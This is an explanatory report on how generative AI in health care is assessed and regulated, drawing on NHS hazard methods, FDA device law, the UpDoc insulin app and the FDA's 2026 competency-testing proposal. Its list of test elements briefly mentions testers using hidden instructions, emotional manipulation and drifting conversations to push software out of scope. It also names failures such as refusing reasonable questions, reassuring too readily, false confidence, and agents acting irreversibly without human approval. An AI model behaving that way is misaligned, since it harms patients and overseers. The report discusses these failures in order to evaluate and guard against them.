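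The World Health Organization published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, generative models that can take in more than one kind of data, such as text and images. It advises deployers not to use a model where they know that biased training data or the local context makes it unsuitable, and to tell users about risks and about errors that have harmed people. It also recommends that governments require independent audits after release when a model is used on a large scale.

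The National Health Service (NHS) in England has the most detailed procedure. Its standard DCB0160 covers health IT in general and predates the current wave of generative AI. The standard requires a health organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The organisation must also keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on the manufacturer. The guidance for these standards includes an example matrix that combines a hazard's severity and likelihood into a risk rating from 1 to 5.

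### One hazard from start to finish

The NHS standards don't bind an American company, but Wrenfield can use the method. Suppose it wants to launch configuration B, in which the software tells patients how urgent their symptoms are.

The team describes each hazard as a cause and a result. For example, the software tells a patient who is having a heart attack to book a routine appointment or care for herself at home, and she delays calling an ambulance. "Inaccurate triage" would be too vague to act on. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the risk of missing critical situations with the risk of identifying too many, so the team logs unnecessary ambulance calls as a separate hazard.

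The team rates severity using the NHS matrix, in which the death of one patient is "major", the second-highest of five levels, and the deaths of several are "catastrophic". The team chooses "major" here and makes a separate entry for a faulty model update that misdirects many patients at once.

**Rate the likelihood.** The NHS guidance describes likelihood in words, so Wrenfield sets its own numbers. "High" means one to ten cases a year, "medium" means one case every one to ten years, and "low" means one every ten to a hundred years. Hospital letters show that 20 of last year's 10,000 messages about symptoms came from patients who were having a heart attack. The team runs each of those 20 messages through the software ten times, because its answers vary. Of the 200 answers, 14 (7%) advise waiting. With 20 such messages a year, that rate would mean 1.4 missed heart attacks a year, which is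 a high likelihood. Combined with major severity, this gives a rating of 4, so Wrenfield must reduce the risk before launch.

**Choosing a control.** The nurses' weekly reading of a sample would come too late to help a patient having a heart attack, so the team considers a simple rule. If a message mentions the chest, arm, jaw or breathing, the patient immediately sees advice to call an ambulance, and a nurse phones her. Twelve of the 14 wrong answers were replies to such messages. The rule would have missed the other two, which went to one woman who had written about indigestion and tiredness.

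The team then adds a second control, in which the software holds every "routine" or "home" answer until a nurse has read it. The team assumes nurses would catch seven in ten of the remaining errors.

| Version | Missed heart attacks a year | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration B as designed | 1.4 | High | 4 |
| With the symptom rule | 0.2 | Medium | 3 |
| With the rule and the nurse's check | 0.06 | Low | 3 |

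The nurse's check cuts the expected number of missed heart attacks by more than two-thirds, but the rating stays the same because the matrix's bands are so broad. A team that looked only at the ratings might drop the check as useless.

**Each risk needs an owner.** Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, argues that health systems need to define who owns the risks of a clinical AI tool throughout its life. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes a RACI matrix for this, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. At Wrenfield, the head of nursing is accountable for the nurse's check. The product maker maintains the symptom rule and must give notice before it changes the model. The clinical safety officer reruns the 20 messages after every change and can switch the software off.

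Under the NHS guidance, a rating of 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical, so someone still has to decide. IHI's questions can help: what is the least benefit that would justify the tool, and how much risk of harm will the organisation accept? Wrenfield rejects configuration B as designed. It approves the version with both controls, but only during nurses' working hours, because patients would get emergency advice in seconds instead of waiting hours in a queue. If one emergency is missed, Wrenfield will suspend the service until the team has reviewed what happened.

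These numbers are uncertain. If three of the 20 patients had written about indigestion and received wrong answers as often as that one woman did, the middle row would show 0.6 a year. Nobody at Wrenfield has measured the seven-in-ten figure either. The log records both assumptions, so a sceptical colleague can see what to challenge.

### Weak evidence, long lists and small clinics

No one has shown that using any of the four instruments reduces harm to patients. Moëll and Sand Aronsson infer the value of their strategies from other fields, including needle exchanges. Tilton and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP still needs field tests, including of whether different reviewers reach the same verdict. A list of questions, such as that of Zhou and colleagues, can reasonably be held to a lower standard of proof than a medicine, since it mainly takes up staff time. This argument is weaker for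 scores and tiers, because a manager may treat a low score as permission to launch.

The lists also overlap, and bias and governance appear in nearly all of them. The Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance has seven elements, the certification has five areas, and CHAI has eight playbooks. Ferreira and Rosa list five dimensions, and ethicists list ten concepts of responsible use. A small team could spend weeks describing the same risk on different forms. CHAI says its playbooks and the certification are closely aligned, and the Joint Commission and CHAI advise organisations to use their existing quality and safety committees where possible. Wrenfield could reasonably keep one hazard log and use the other lists to check it for gaps.

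Assessing AI is harder for small providers. Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and may lack the staff to audit an algorithm. Among hospitals that used AI, 61% had checked its accuracy locally, and only 44% had checked for bias using their own data. CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, also cites high staff turnover and little bargaining power with vendors. CHAI describes its playbooks as scalable for such centres and has released a shared tool for categorising risk.

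Templates save writing time, but they can't supply missing data. A clinic with 500 symptom messages a year and the same rate of heart attacks as Wrenfield would have one past case to test instead of 20.

Palmieri and colleagues think it would be more rational for a body with authority to do much of this work once, much as hospitals rely on state licensing to establish that a doctor is competent. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to do it. The Biden administration favoured this approach, but the Trump administration opposes it, and critics fear that a coalition with so much industry involvement would entrench the dominant vendors. IHI's warning about unrealistic test conditions also applies to these laboratories. It would probably be sensible for a central body to test the software's general performance and for each provider to check its own staffing, patients and emergency routes.

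Enforcement is weak in the United States. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not made its AI guidance a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. The newer certification and the reporting of safety events are both voluntary. The Joint Commission and CHAI defend voluntary reporting by arguing that mandatory rules could stifle useful innovation.

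The guidance may still matter in court. Judges hold health organisations to a standard of reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues expect guidance from reputable bodies to influence what counts as reasonable. A doctor might cite the guidance to argue that checking the software was the hospital's job. A small hospital that can't afford to comply would then be in a difficult position, although a court might take its resources into account. Any such case would come after a patient had been harmed.

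## Medical device law: judging the product by its intended use

The Joint Commission's AI guidance is voluntary for hospitals, but a company that sells a medical device in the United States without the authorisation it needs breaks federal law, and the FDA can take it to court. Device law also puts most of the work on the maker, which produces the evidence once for all its customers.

A device regulator considers four questions in order: whether a software function is a medical device, how risky it is, what evidence the maker needs before selling it, and what the maker must do when the software changes. The last three apply only if the function is a device, which is why much of the dispute about generative AI in health care concerns definitions.

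### What makes software a device

In US law, a product is a device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee, explains that regulators look for the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. They can infer it from the company's statements, the product's design or how the company distributes it. A "not medical advice" footer would probably not stop an app from counting as a device if the company advertises that it can tell people whether their chest pain is an emergency.

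A foundation model generally has no medical intended use, because its developer offers it for general tasks such as writing and programming. A company that builds triage software on the model may still be selling a medical device. The FDA also looks at each software function separately, so Wrenfield's software could include both a device function that judges urgency and a non-device function that books appointments.

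Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. Slides from the FDA list the software that the act excludes: administrative support, general wellness tools unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, tools that store or display data, and some clinical decision support. For certain other low-risk products, the FDA practises enforcement discretion, which means it doesn't enforce the device rules even though they may apply. One example is an app that looks up whether the literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug.

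Generative AI makes these boundaries harder to maintain. In its 2024 paper, the FDA imagined the same herb app built on a generative model. Without good controls, the app might recommend a different combination, giving treatment advice its maker never intended to offer. Software that summarises a consultation might add a diagnosis nobody had mentioned. In both cases the product would be doing something the FDA regulates, even though its label was unchanged.

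### Advice that a clinician can check

The exclusion for decision support matters most to Wrenfield's configuration A, in which software drafts replies for a nurse. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. It is not binding, but it explains how the FDA reads the statute. Software escapes the device definition only if it meets all of these conditions:

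1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
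4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Suppose the software suggests to a nurse that lisinopril may be causing a patient's cough. The patient's message, her medication list and a single potassium result all count as medical information, and a registered nurse counts as a health care professional. If the software also analysed a photograph of a rash that the patient had attached, it would fail the first condition.

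The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, and how the maker developed and validated it. The output should also show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. A draft that contains only a friendly paragraph about coughs includes none of this. It would be much easier to defend if it came with the lisinopril entry from the medication list, the passage on cough from the drug's official labelling, and a note that the software had no records from other clinics.

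The January guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version in one way that suits language models, which often produce a single answer. The FDA still regards one specific output as a directive, which fails the third condition. But *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) explains that the agency will now use enforcement discretion when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that some of its limits had no basis in the statute.

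The leniency doesn't extend to emergencies. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can benefit from it, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device that the FDA intends to regulate. The agency's reason is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which grows when a clinician has no time to consider alternatives. This is awkward for Wrenfield because a drafting tool might be exempt when it answers a message about a cough but a device when it answers one about chest tightness, and nobody knows in advance which message will arrive. The product maker would have to keep urgent messages away from the drafting function or accept regulation.

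The exemption depends on whether the software enables a clinician to check its reasoning, not on whether she actually checks it. A nurse who approves forty drafts an hour may check none of them, and the software would still be exempt.

The exemption covers only software that makes recommendations to health care professionals, and the FDA states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The argument for exempting decision support also doesn't apply to patients, because it depends on a trained reader who can spot a bad recommendation. Configuration B, which tells patients how urgent their symptoms are, is therefore a device however well it performs. Configuration C can't use the exemption either, because no professional reviews a renewal before it takes effect. A state waiver such as Utah's cannot set aside a federal statute.

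### Risk class and the route to sale

The FDA assigns every device to one of three classes. Class I devices carry the least risk, and most of them need no review before sale. Class II devices may have to meet special controls, such as a requirement to monitor performance after launch. Class III devices need the most regulatory control. The class, and the existence of a similar product, determine the route:

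| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one, called the predicate |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no such predicate | The device is reasonably safe and effective under the controls for its class |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective, usually on the basis of clinical data |

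For a 510(k), the maker must show that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and that any difference in technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In its 2024 paper, the FDA thought that a generative version of an ordinary device would probably fail the second test, even with an identical intended use, because its outputs are less certain. Its maker would then need the De Novo route or premarket approval.

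A successful De Novo request creates a new type of device that competitors can then use as a predicate, so the first company pays for evidence that helps its rivals. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that companies were waiting for the FDA to clarify what it wants because "No one really wants to be the guinea pig." Configuration B would face this problem because it has no obvious predicate. The FDA might even put it in Class III, since a missed heart attack can kill.

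No rule fixes how much evidence is enough. For a generative device, the 2024 paper suggests that reviewers may want the instructions built into the product, the settings that control how much its answers vary, the data behind any further training, and test results. They may also want details of the foundation model that its developer has not shared with the product maker. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its general guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical device software on 7 January 2026, the day after it relaxed the rules on decision support.

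The FDA's TEMPO pilot also exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Plans for changing the software

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a major change to the device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A maker that builds software on another company's model may not control when such changes happen. Under the FDA's long-standing policy on off-the-shelf software, the manufacturer gives up control over that software's updates but stays responsible for the device. If the model developer replaced the model behind Wrenfield's software, the product maker would have to determine whether the change was significant, possibly after it had taken effect.

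In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make to the device, the tests it will run after each one and the results that count as a pass. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and later changes that stay within it need no new submission.

Such plans work best for software that always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose a plan requires a language model to answer all 1,000 test messages acceptably, and the model has a 99.9% chance of doing so for each message. It has only a 37% chance of passing the test (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368), so the maker could fail its own test without having changed anything. A realistic plan would have to allow some failures, and the FDA and the maker would have to agree on how many and of what kind.

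### UpDoc's insulin app

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281), 85 days after receiving the application (FDA, 2025). McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc's maker announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, describing it as the first for medical device software that uses patient-facing language models.

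The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the app calculates insulin doses. A clinician enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the target blood glucose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, text or manual entry. The app then calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan.

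The company's summary in the clearance file describes some additional safeguards. By default, one adjustment can't exceed 20% in either direction. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

UpDoc went through the 510(k) process, with d-Nav, an existing insulin dose calculator, as its predicate. The FDA put the app in Class II under the regulation titled "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which also covers drug dose calculators. UpDoc differed from d-Nav mainly in its voice and chat interfaces, its recording of symptoms and its lock.

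The company compared UpDoc with another calculator. It submitted software documentation, cybersecurity tests and human factors studies, in which patients and clinicians carried out the tasks that matter for safety. It did no clinical testing, so the file has no data on whether people who use UpDoc control their diabetes better, or have fewer episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, than people in ordinary care.

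The approved change plan covers default settings, new insulins, extra dosing features, the design and languages of the interface, and new ways of entering data. Each change must pass every automated test, and the dosing must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

These FDA documents don't mention a language model, only a "Conversation Service" called the UpDoc Agent. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a locked algorithm sets the dose while the language model handles the conversation. A hallucination therefore can't change the formula, but it might change one of the inputs. If a patient says "one-fourteen" and the app records 140, the algorithm will calculate the wrong dose. The public record gives no error rate for recording what patients say, and the change plan has no category for replacing the language model.

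In September 2026, less than three months after UpDoc's announcement, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. A spokesperson for the US health department had told the publication that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. UpDoc's product probably does not count as one because the FDA's 2024 paper used that term for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality, and UpDoc's dose comes from an ordinary calculation.

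Neither the FDA nor MedTech Dive has given this explanation, and the line is debatable, since patients report their data and receive their instructions through the conversation. If UpDoc describes its product accurately, the trade press overstated the clearance. The FDA has cleared a device that contains a language model, but apparently none in which the model makes the medical decision.

### The European Union

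The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs has its own criteria, and all other software is in Class I. From Class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices.

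The regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can check, so software that suggests a drug side effect to a nurse could be exempt in the United States and need a certificate in Europe. On a literal reading, configuration B belongs in Class III because a wrong answer about a heart attack can kill, though an assessor might accept a lower class. A provider organisation can also take on the manufacturer's duties by changing a product's intended purpose, as Wrenfield would if it bought software sold for drafting and used it with patients.

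The AI Act adds a second set of rules. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment. In practice, this covers most AI software in Class IIa or above. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers clear instructions, design for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. Deployers must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and monitor the system.

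These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone them. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028. The date for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III is 2 December 2027. That list includes emergency patient triage, so it could cover configuration B. A system in both categories follows the assessment procedure in device law. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026.

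Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI feature that only assists users or makes a service more efficient no longer counts, even inside a regulated product. However, Paul, Weiss advises that a system can be high-risk because of the realistic ways it could fail, as well as its stated purpose. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would simplify the device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws.

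### The United Kingdom and Australia

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and have no Rule 11. In 2025, much standalone software fell into Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products, and the government planned to move some of it into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. NHS England interprets "device" fairly broadly, and under its 2025 guidance on AI note-taking, tools that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to be medical devices. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

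Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates software differently depending on whether it advises patients or clinicians. Software that itself diagnoses or screens for a condition that could kill without urgent treatment is in Class III. Software that gives a health professional information for making the same diagnosis is one class lower. Australia also exempts some decision support software from registration if it is for health professionals, doesn't process images or signals directly and doesn't replace clinical judgement. Unlike exempt software in the United States, these products remain medical devices, and their makers must still notify the regulator and meet its safety principles.

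### What legal force adds

The best argument for device law is that a maker can't opt out of it. UpDoc's clearance letter states that significantly changing the device outside the agreed plan without a new submission would violate federal law as adulteration and misbranding. The letter also lists duties that continue after sale: registering the device, running a quality system, labelling it truthfully and reporting adverse events. A telehealth company that buys a cleared product benefits from these duties without negotiating them, which helps small clinics with little bargaining power.

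The review also covers things that a provider organisation would struggle to test, since few clinics could inspect a product's source documentation or try to break its security. The human factors studies are particularly valuable for telehealth, because people using a language model in the British experiment did far worse than the model did alone. A maker that has to watch representative patients use its product might discover such a problem before launch.

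The FDA also publishes its reasons, so anyone can read that UpDoc did no clinical testing, and a clinic can decide whether that is good enough. The record leaves out the language model, which is a serious gap, but clinics rarely get even this much information about unregulated tools.

### Chatbots without a medical purpose

Device law doesn't cover the tools that patients use most. MedTech Dive reported that general chatbots fall outside the FDA's remit, and the ethicist Kellie Owens called them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Wrenfield would need authorisation for software that advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The same patient could get the same advice from a general chatbot that no device regulator had reviewed, perhaps one built on the same foundation model. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic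 conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

Judging products by their intended use keeps the FDA's workload manageable. If any possible medical use made a product a device, the agency would also have to review search engines and general writing software. The test holds companies to their claims, but it gives them a reason to claim less. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said that it needed no premarket submission. A user with diabetes may not notice the difference between wellness advice and medical advice about the same glucose readings.

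Regulators can infer a product's intended use from its design and distribution. A chatbot company that invited users to upload their medical records and ask about symptoms would have a weaker claim that its product has no medical purpose. Whether the FDA would pursue such a company depends as much on politics as on law.

### Testing a conversation

Premarket testing developed around products with narrow inputs and outputs. To test software that detects a collapsed lung, a maker can collect several thousand X-rays, have radiologists label them and count the software's errors. Each image is a complete case, and the software has only two possible answers.

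A conversation about symptoms has no fixed list of cases to test. If a patient could say any of 20 medically different things at each turn, five turns would allow 3.2 million different conversations (20⁵), before counting differences in wording. The 2024 FDA paper acknowledges that it is "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". A maker can still test a sample of conversations, but the results are weak evidence about the rest, since a model that handles chest pain well in one wording may fail in another. In 2024 the FDA responded by relying more on monitoring after sale, and its August 2026 discussion paper proposes testing a model's competence in a way closer to how doctors are tested.

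Makers can also reduce the problem by giving the model less to decide, as UpDoc did. Wrenfield could build configuration C the same way. A language model would ask the patient about her lisinopril, fixed rules written by a clinician would decide on the renewal, and any answer outside the rules, such as a new cough, would stop the process and alert a nurse. Testers could check the rules exhaustively and concentrate on whether the model records answers correctly. This design would help little with configuration B, where the model's whole job is to interpret an open-ended description of symptoms.

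## The FDA's 2026 proposal: autonomy, consequence and tested competence

On 18 August 2026 the FDA suggested judging conversational software by testing a range of skills and then checking performance in more realistic settings. Medical examiners assess new doctors in a similar way, without testing them on every illness they might meet. The idea appears in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper also covers how to rate a device's risk and monitor it after sale.

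The paper has no legal force. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and does not intend it to state what evidence companies will have to supply, so the agency could refuse an application from a company that followed every suggestion in it. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA already has legal authority for these approaches or would need new powers.

Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm compares the FDA's paper with the agency's earlier work on AI devices in general, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021. The main guidance came years later, but the first predetermined change control plans emerged as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Ideas from the new paper could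 also influence individual reviews before any guidance exists.

### What the software does and what a mistake costs

The FDA would rate each software function on two scales, which Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes as what the function does and how serious the consequences could be if its output is wrong.

The activity scale has four steps. At the first, software gives information without directing action, such as a cardiovascular risk score. At the second, its information directs action, such as an explicit warning to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth it acts alone. The consequence scale runs from limited to severe. Risk rises along both scales, from software that only informs and whose mistakes do little harm to software that acts alone and whose mistakes could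 kill.

The most detailed account of the paper is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review. It lists the FDA's own examples, in all of which the software only produces words. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on adjusting basal insulin, the slow-acting dose that many people with diabetes take every day, is high.

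In the other two examples, the software acts alone. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug to treat a stroke. A mistaken course of antibiotics usually does limited harm, although an allergic reaction can be serious, whereas a clot-dissolving drug can kill someone whose stroke is a bleed. The grid doesn't clearly rank the chest pain advice against the strep prescription, because mistaken advice could have worse consequences but the prescribing software acts more independently.

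Adding "talk to your doctor" to an output would not lower a function's score, because the FDA would judge how directive the output is by its substance, on a continuum. If software tells a man with chest tightness, "This is probably heartburn, so take an antacid tonight and talk to your doctor", he will probably stay at home that night despite the advice to talk to his doctor, even though he may need urgent care.

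Conversations complicate the rating because they can become more directive as they go on. A patient might begin by asking what angina is and finish by asking whether she can wait until Monday to seek care. The FDA therefore suggests assessing realistic whole conversations. A maker that tested only opening questions could accurately report that its software gave general information, but miss more directive advice given later.

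### Patients as users, and the harm of too much caution

The FDA suggests that a function may score higher on consequences when patients use it directly, because they can't check the output. A nurse may notice that a draft about colds doesn't account for lisinopril, but the patient may not, so the same omission is more likely to cause harm.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to presume that patient-facing tools are riskier. The Chamber is a business federation whose members include device makers, foundation model companies and health systems. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change to a medicine, and wants the FDA to consider what happens between the output and the clinical decision.

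That is a reasonable test, and the FDA's wording allows it by saying that patient-facing functions "may" move up the scale. But in telehealth, often no one but the patient sees the output before a decision is made. A tool meant to prepare a patient for an appointment could reassure her enough that she cancels it.

The FDA would also count over-triage as a harm. If it counted only missed emergencies, useless software that sent every patient to hospital could get a perfect safety score. Its users would crowd emergency departments, pay for visits they didn't need and perhaps learn to ignore its warnings. The Chamber agrees that the assessment should reflect harm from both over-triage and missed emergencies. Neither the FDA nor the Chamber has proposed how many unnecessary visits should count as much as one missed heart attack.

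### Ten elements of competence

In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes the FDA as doubting that testing a sample of inputs and outputs is practical for generative devices. The FDA instead suggests a "competency-based approach", which its press release says was inspired "at a high level" by how physicians are trained and evaluated.

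The first stage is benchmarking, which means running many tests quickly without patients. The maker would test the finished product as it intends to deploy it, so a foundation model's high score on a medical exam would not count as a result for the product Wrenfield bought. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk.

Three elements concern safety. Testers would check whether the software recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, how long it takes to escalate, and whether it reassures people too readily. They would also try to push it outside its proper scope through hidden instructions, emotional manipulation or a long conversation that drifts. Software that refuses reasonable questions would fail this element too. The third element is calibration, meaning that the software's confidence should match its reliability and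 that it should defer to a clinician when unsure. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.

Four elements cover clinical proficiency:

- Clinical knowledge includes current guidelines, drug interactions, and reasons not to give a treatment to a particular patient.
- Information gathering covers follow-up questions and whether the software settles on an answer too soon. This matters because people in the British experiment often left out information the model needed.
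- Measurement covers doses that depend on weight or kidney function, conversions between units, and implausible values, such as a body weight of 700 kilograms.
- Communication covers plain language, empathy and coercive wording. It also covers automation bias, so testers would look at whether the software's manner encourages people to accept its answers uncritically.

Two elements concern generalisability, or whether good results hold when conditions change. For robustness, testers would repeat the same question, paraphrase it, change the order of the information and extend the conversation. They would also compare results across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels, because an average score could hide poor results for one group. Software that judged urgency correctly for 95% of fluent English speakers and 70% of everyone else would score 90% overall if fluent speakers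 made up four-fifths of the test.

The last element applies to agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software. Testers would check whether such a system stays within its safety limits, detects when a tool fails, and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. For example, if Wrenfield's renewal software queries a database about drug interactions and gets no response, it should treat the answer as unknown, since an empty result may look the same as a safe one. Covington notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agentic systems but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight.

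### Who sets and marks the exam

The FDA wants device makers to set their methods and acceptance criteria before testing, so that nobody can choose a pass mark after seeing the results. It does not supply the pass marks. The grading rubric should be based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts, and the graders should be independent of both the device maker and the company that developed the underlying model.

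A language model could do the marking if it met the same standard of independence. Innolitics welcomes this, and suggests that human experts might mark 1,000 reports to train a model that marks the rest. It has also proposed that experts audit the model's marks, with an acceptance rate above 95%. Even then, a model that marked 10,000 answers could get up to 500 wrong, which may be far more than the number of dangerous answers in the set. A sensible plan would have people check every answer in the highest-risk cases.

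The FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare scores across products and save small makers from building their own tests. The agency recognises that the underlying model may have seen public test questions during training (contamination), that most models may already score close to full marks (saturation), and that the questions may not resemble real patients' messages. Shared benchmarks would quickly develop the first two problems unless someone kept the questions secret and replaced them often.

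The Chamber objects to the word "competency". It wants evaluation tied to specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because a general label would imply human-like ability. The objection is serious because people usually assume that a doctor who can explain a rare disease can also spot an impossible body weight, and a language model doesn't necessarily have both skills. The ten elements partly address this by testing such skills separately, but a single "passed" label on the product would raise the same problem.

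### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device will perform in real care. The second stage, clinical confirmation, has five possible forms, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the software on messages that real patients have already sent. It may add invented cases where real ones are scarce.
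2. In a shadow deployment, the software works on live cases, and its outputs go into a log that neither patients nor their clinicians see.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the software.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the software's handling of real cases, in some designs without knowing whether software or a person produced the answer.
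5. In a prospective study, the maker plans the study in advance and follows patients whose care involves the software. Some of these studies would be randomised trials.

The device's place on the grid would determine how far up the list its maker had to go, so not every device would need a prospective study. But Covington points out that the FDA hasn't specified the level of evidence for any region of the grid.

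Each form on the list tests something different, so the order can mislead. In three months of shadow deployment, Wrenfield would see about 2,500 messages about symptoms, and around five would come from people having a heart attack. If the software gave the wrong advice in 7% of such cases, it would have a 70% chance of making no such mistake in that time (0.93⁵ ≈ 0.70). With 100 actors describing heart attacks, testers would expect to see seven mistakes. Actors are better for finding rare failures and shadow deployment is better for learning what patients actually write, so a high-risk device probably needs both.

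Shadow deployment also can't show how patients respond, since they never see the output. A patient might misread good advice or leave before the last question.

### Good enough compared with whom

Many replies have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the software with clinicians. The standard could be either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", and the choice could determine whether the software passes. Suppose that on 100 test messages, the median clinician agrees with the panel on 85 and the software agrees with the panel on 88. The software beats the median clinician but would fail if the FDA required it to match the panel on 95.

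The median standard fits the way society treats doctors. As Digital Health Insights points out, no strict rule removes human clinicians after a few mistakes. But counting matching answers gives every mistake the same weight. The software's 12 mistakes might include three heart attacks that nearly any nurse would have caught, while the clinician's 15 might all be needless same-day appointments. A fair comparison would count serious errors separately and specify the clinician's working conditions, since a telehealth nurse with a full inbox sees less of a patient than a doctor in an examination room. ATA Action, the telehealth trade organisation, has argued for realistic comparators.

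The FDA acknowledges that studies of this kind may not have the statistical power to show effectiveness by the usual measures. A study could be large enough to show that clinicians approve of the software's answers but too small to show that patients do any better. The agency asks how it should set sample sizes.

### Monitoring in exchange for certainty

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift, meaning a change in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change. The FDA asks whether other software could do some of this monitoring.

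Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, proposed such a trade to an FDA advisory committee in November 2024. The company argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one group of people, months before launch, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics' idea of repeating a fixed test every night is particularly useful for products built on another company's model, because the results might reveal an unannounced change by the model's developer.

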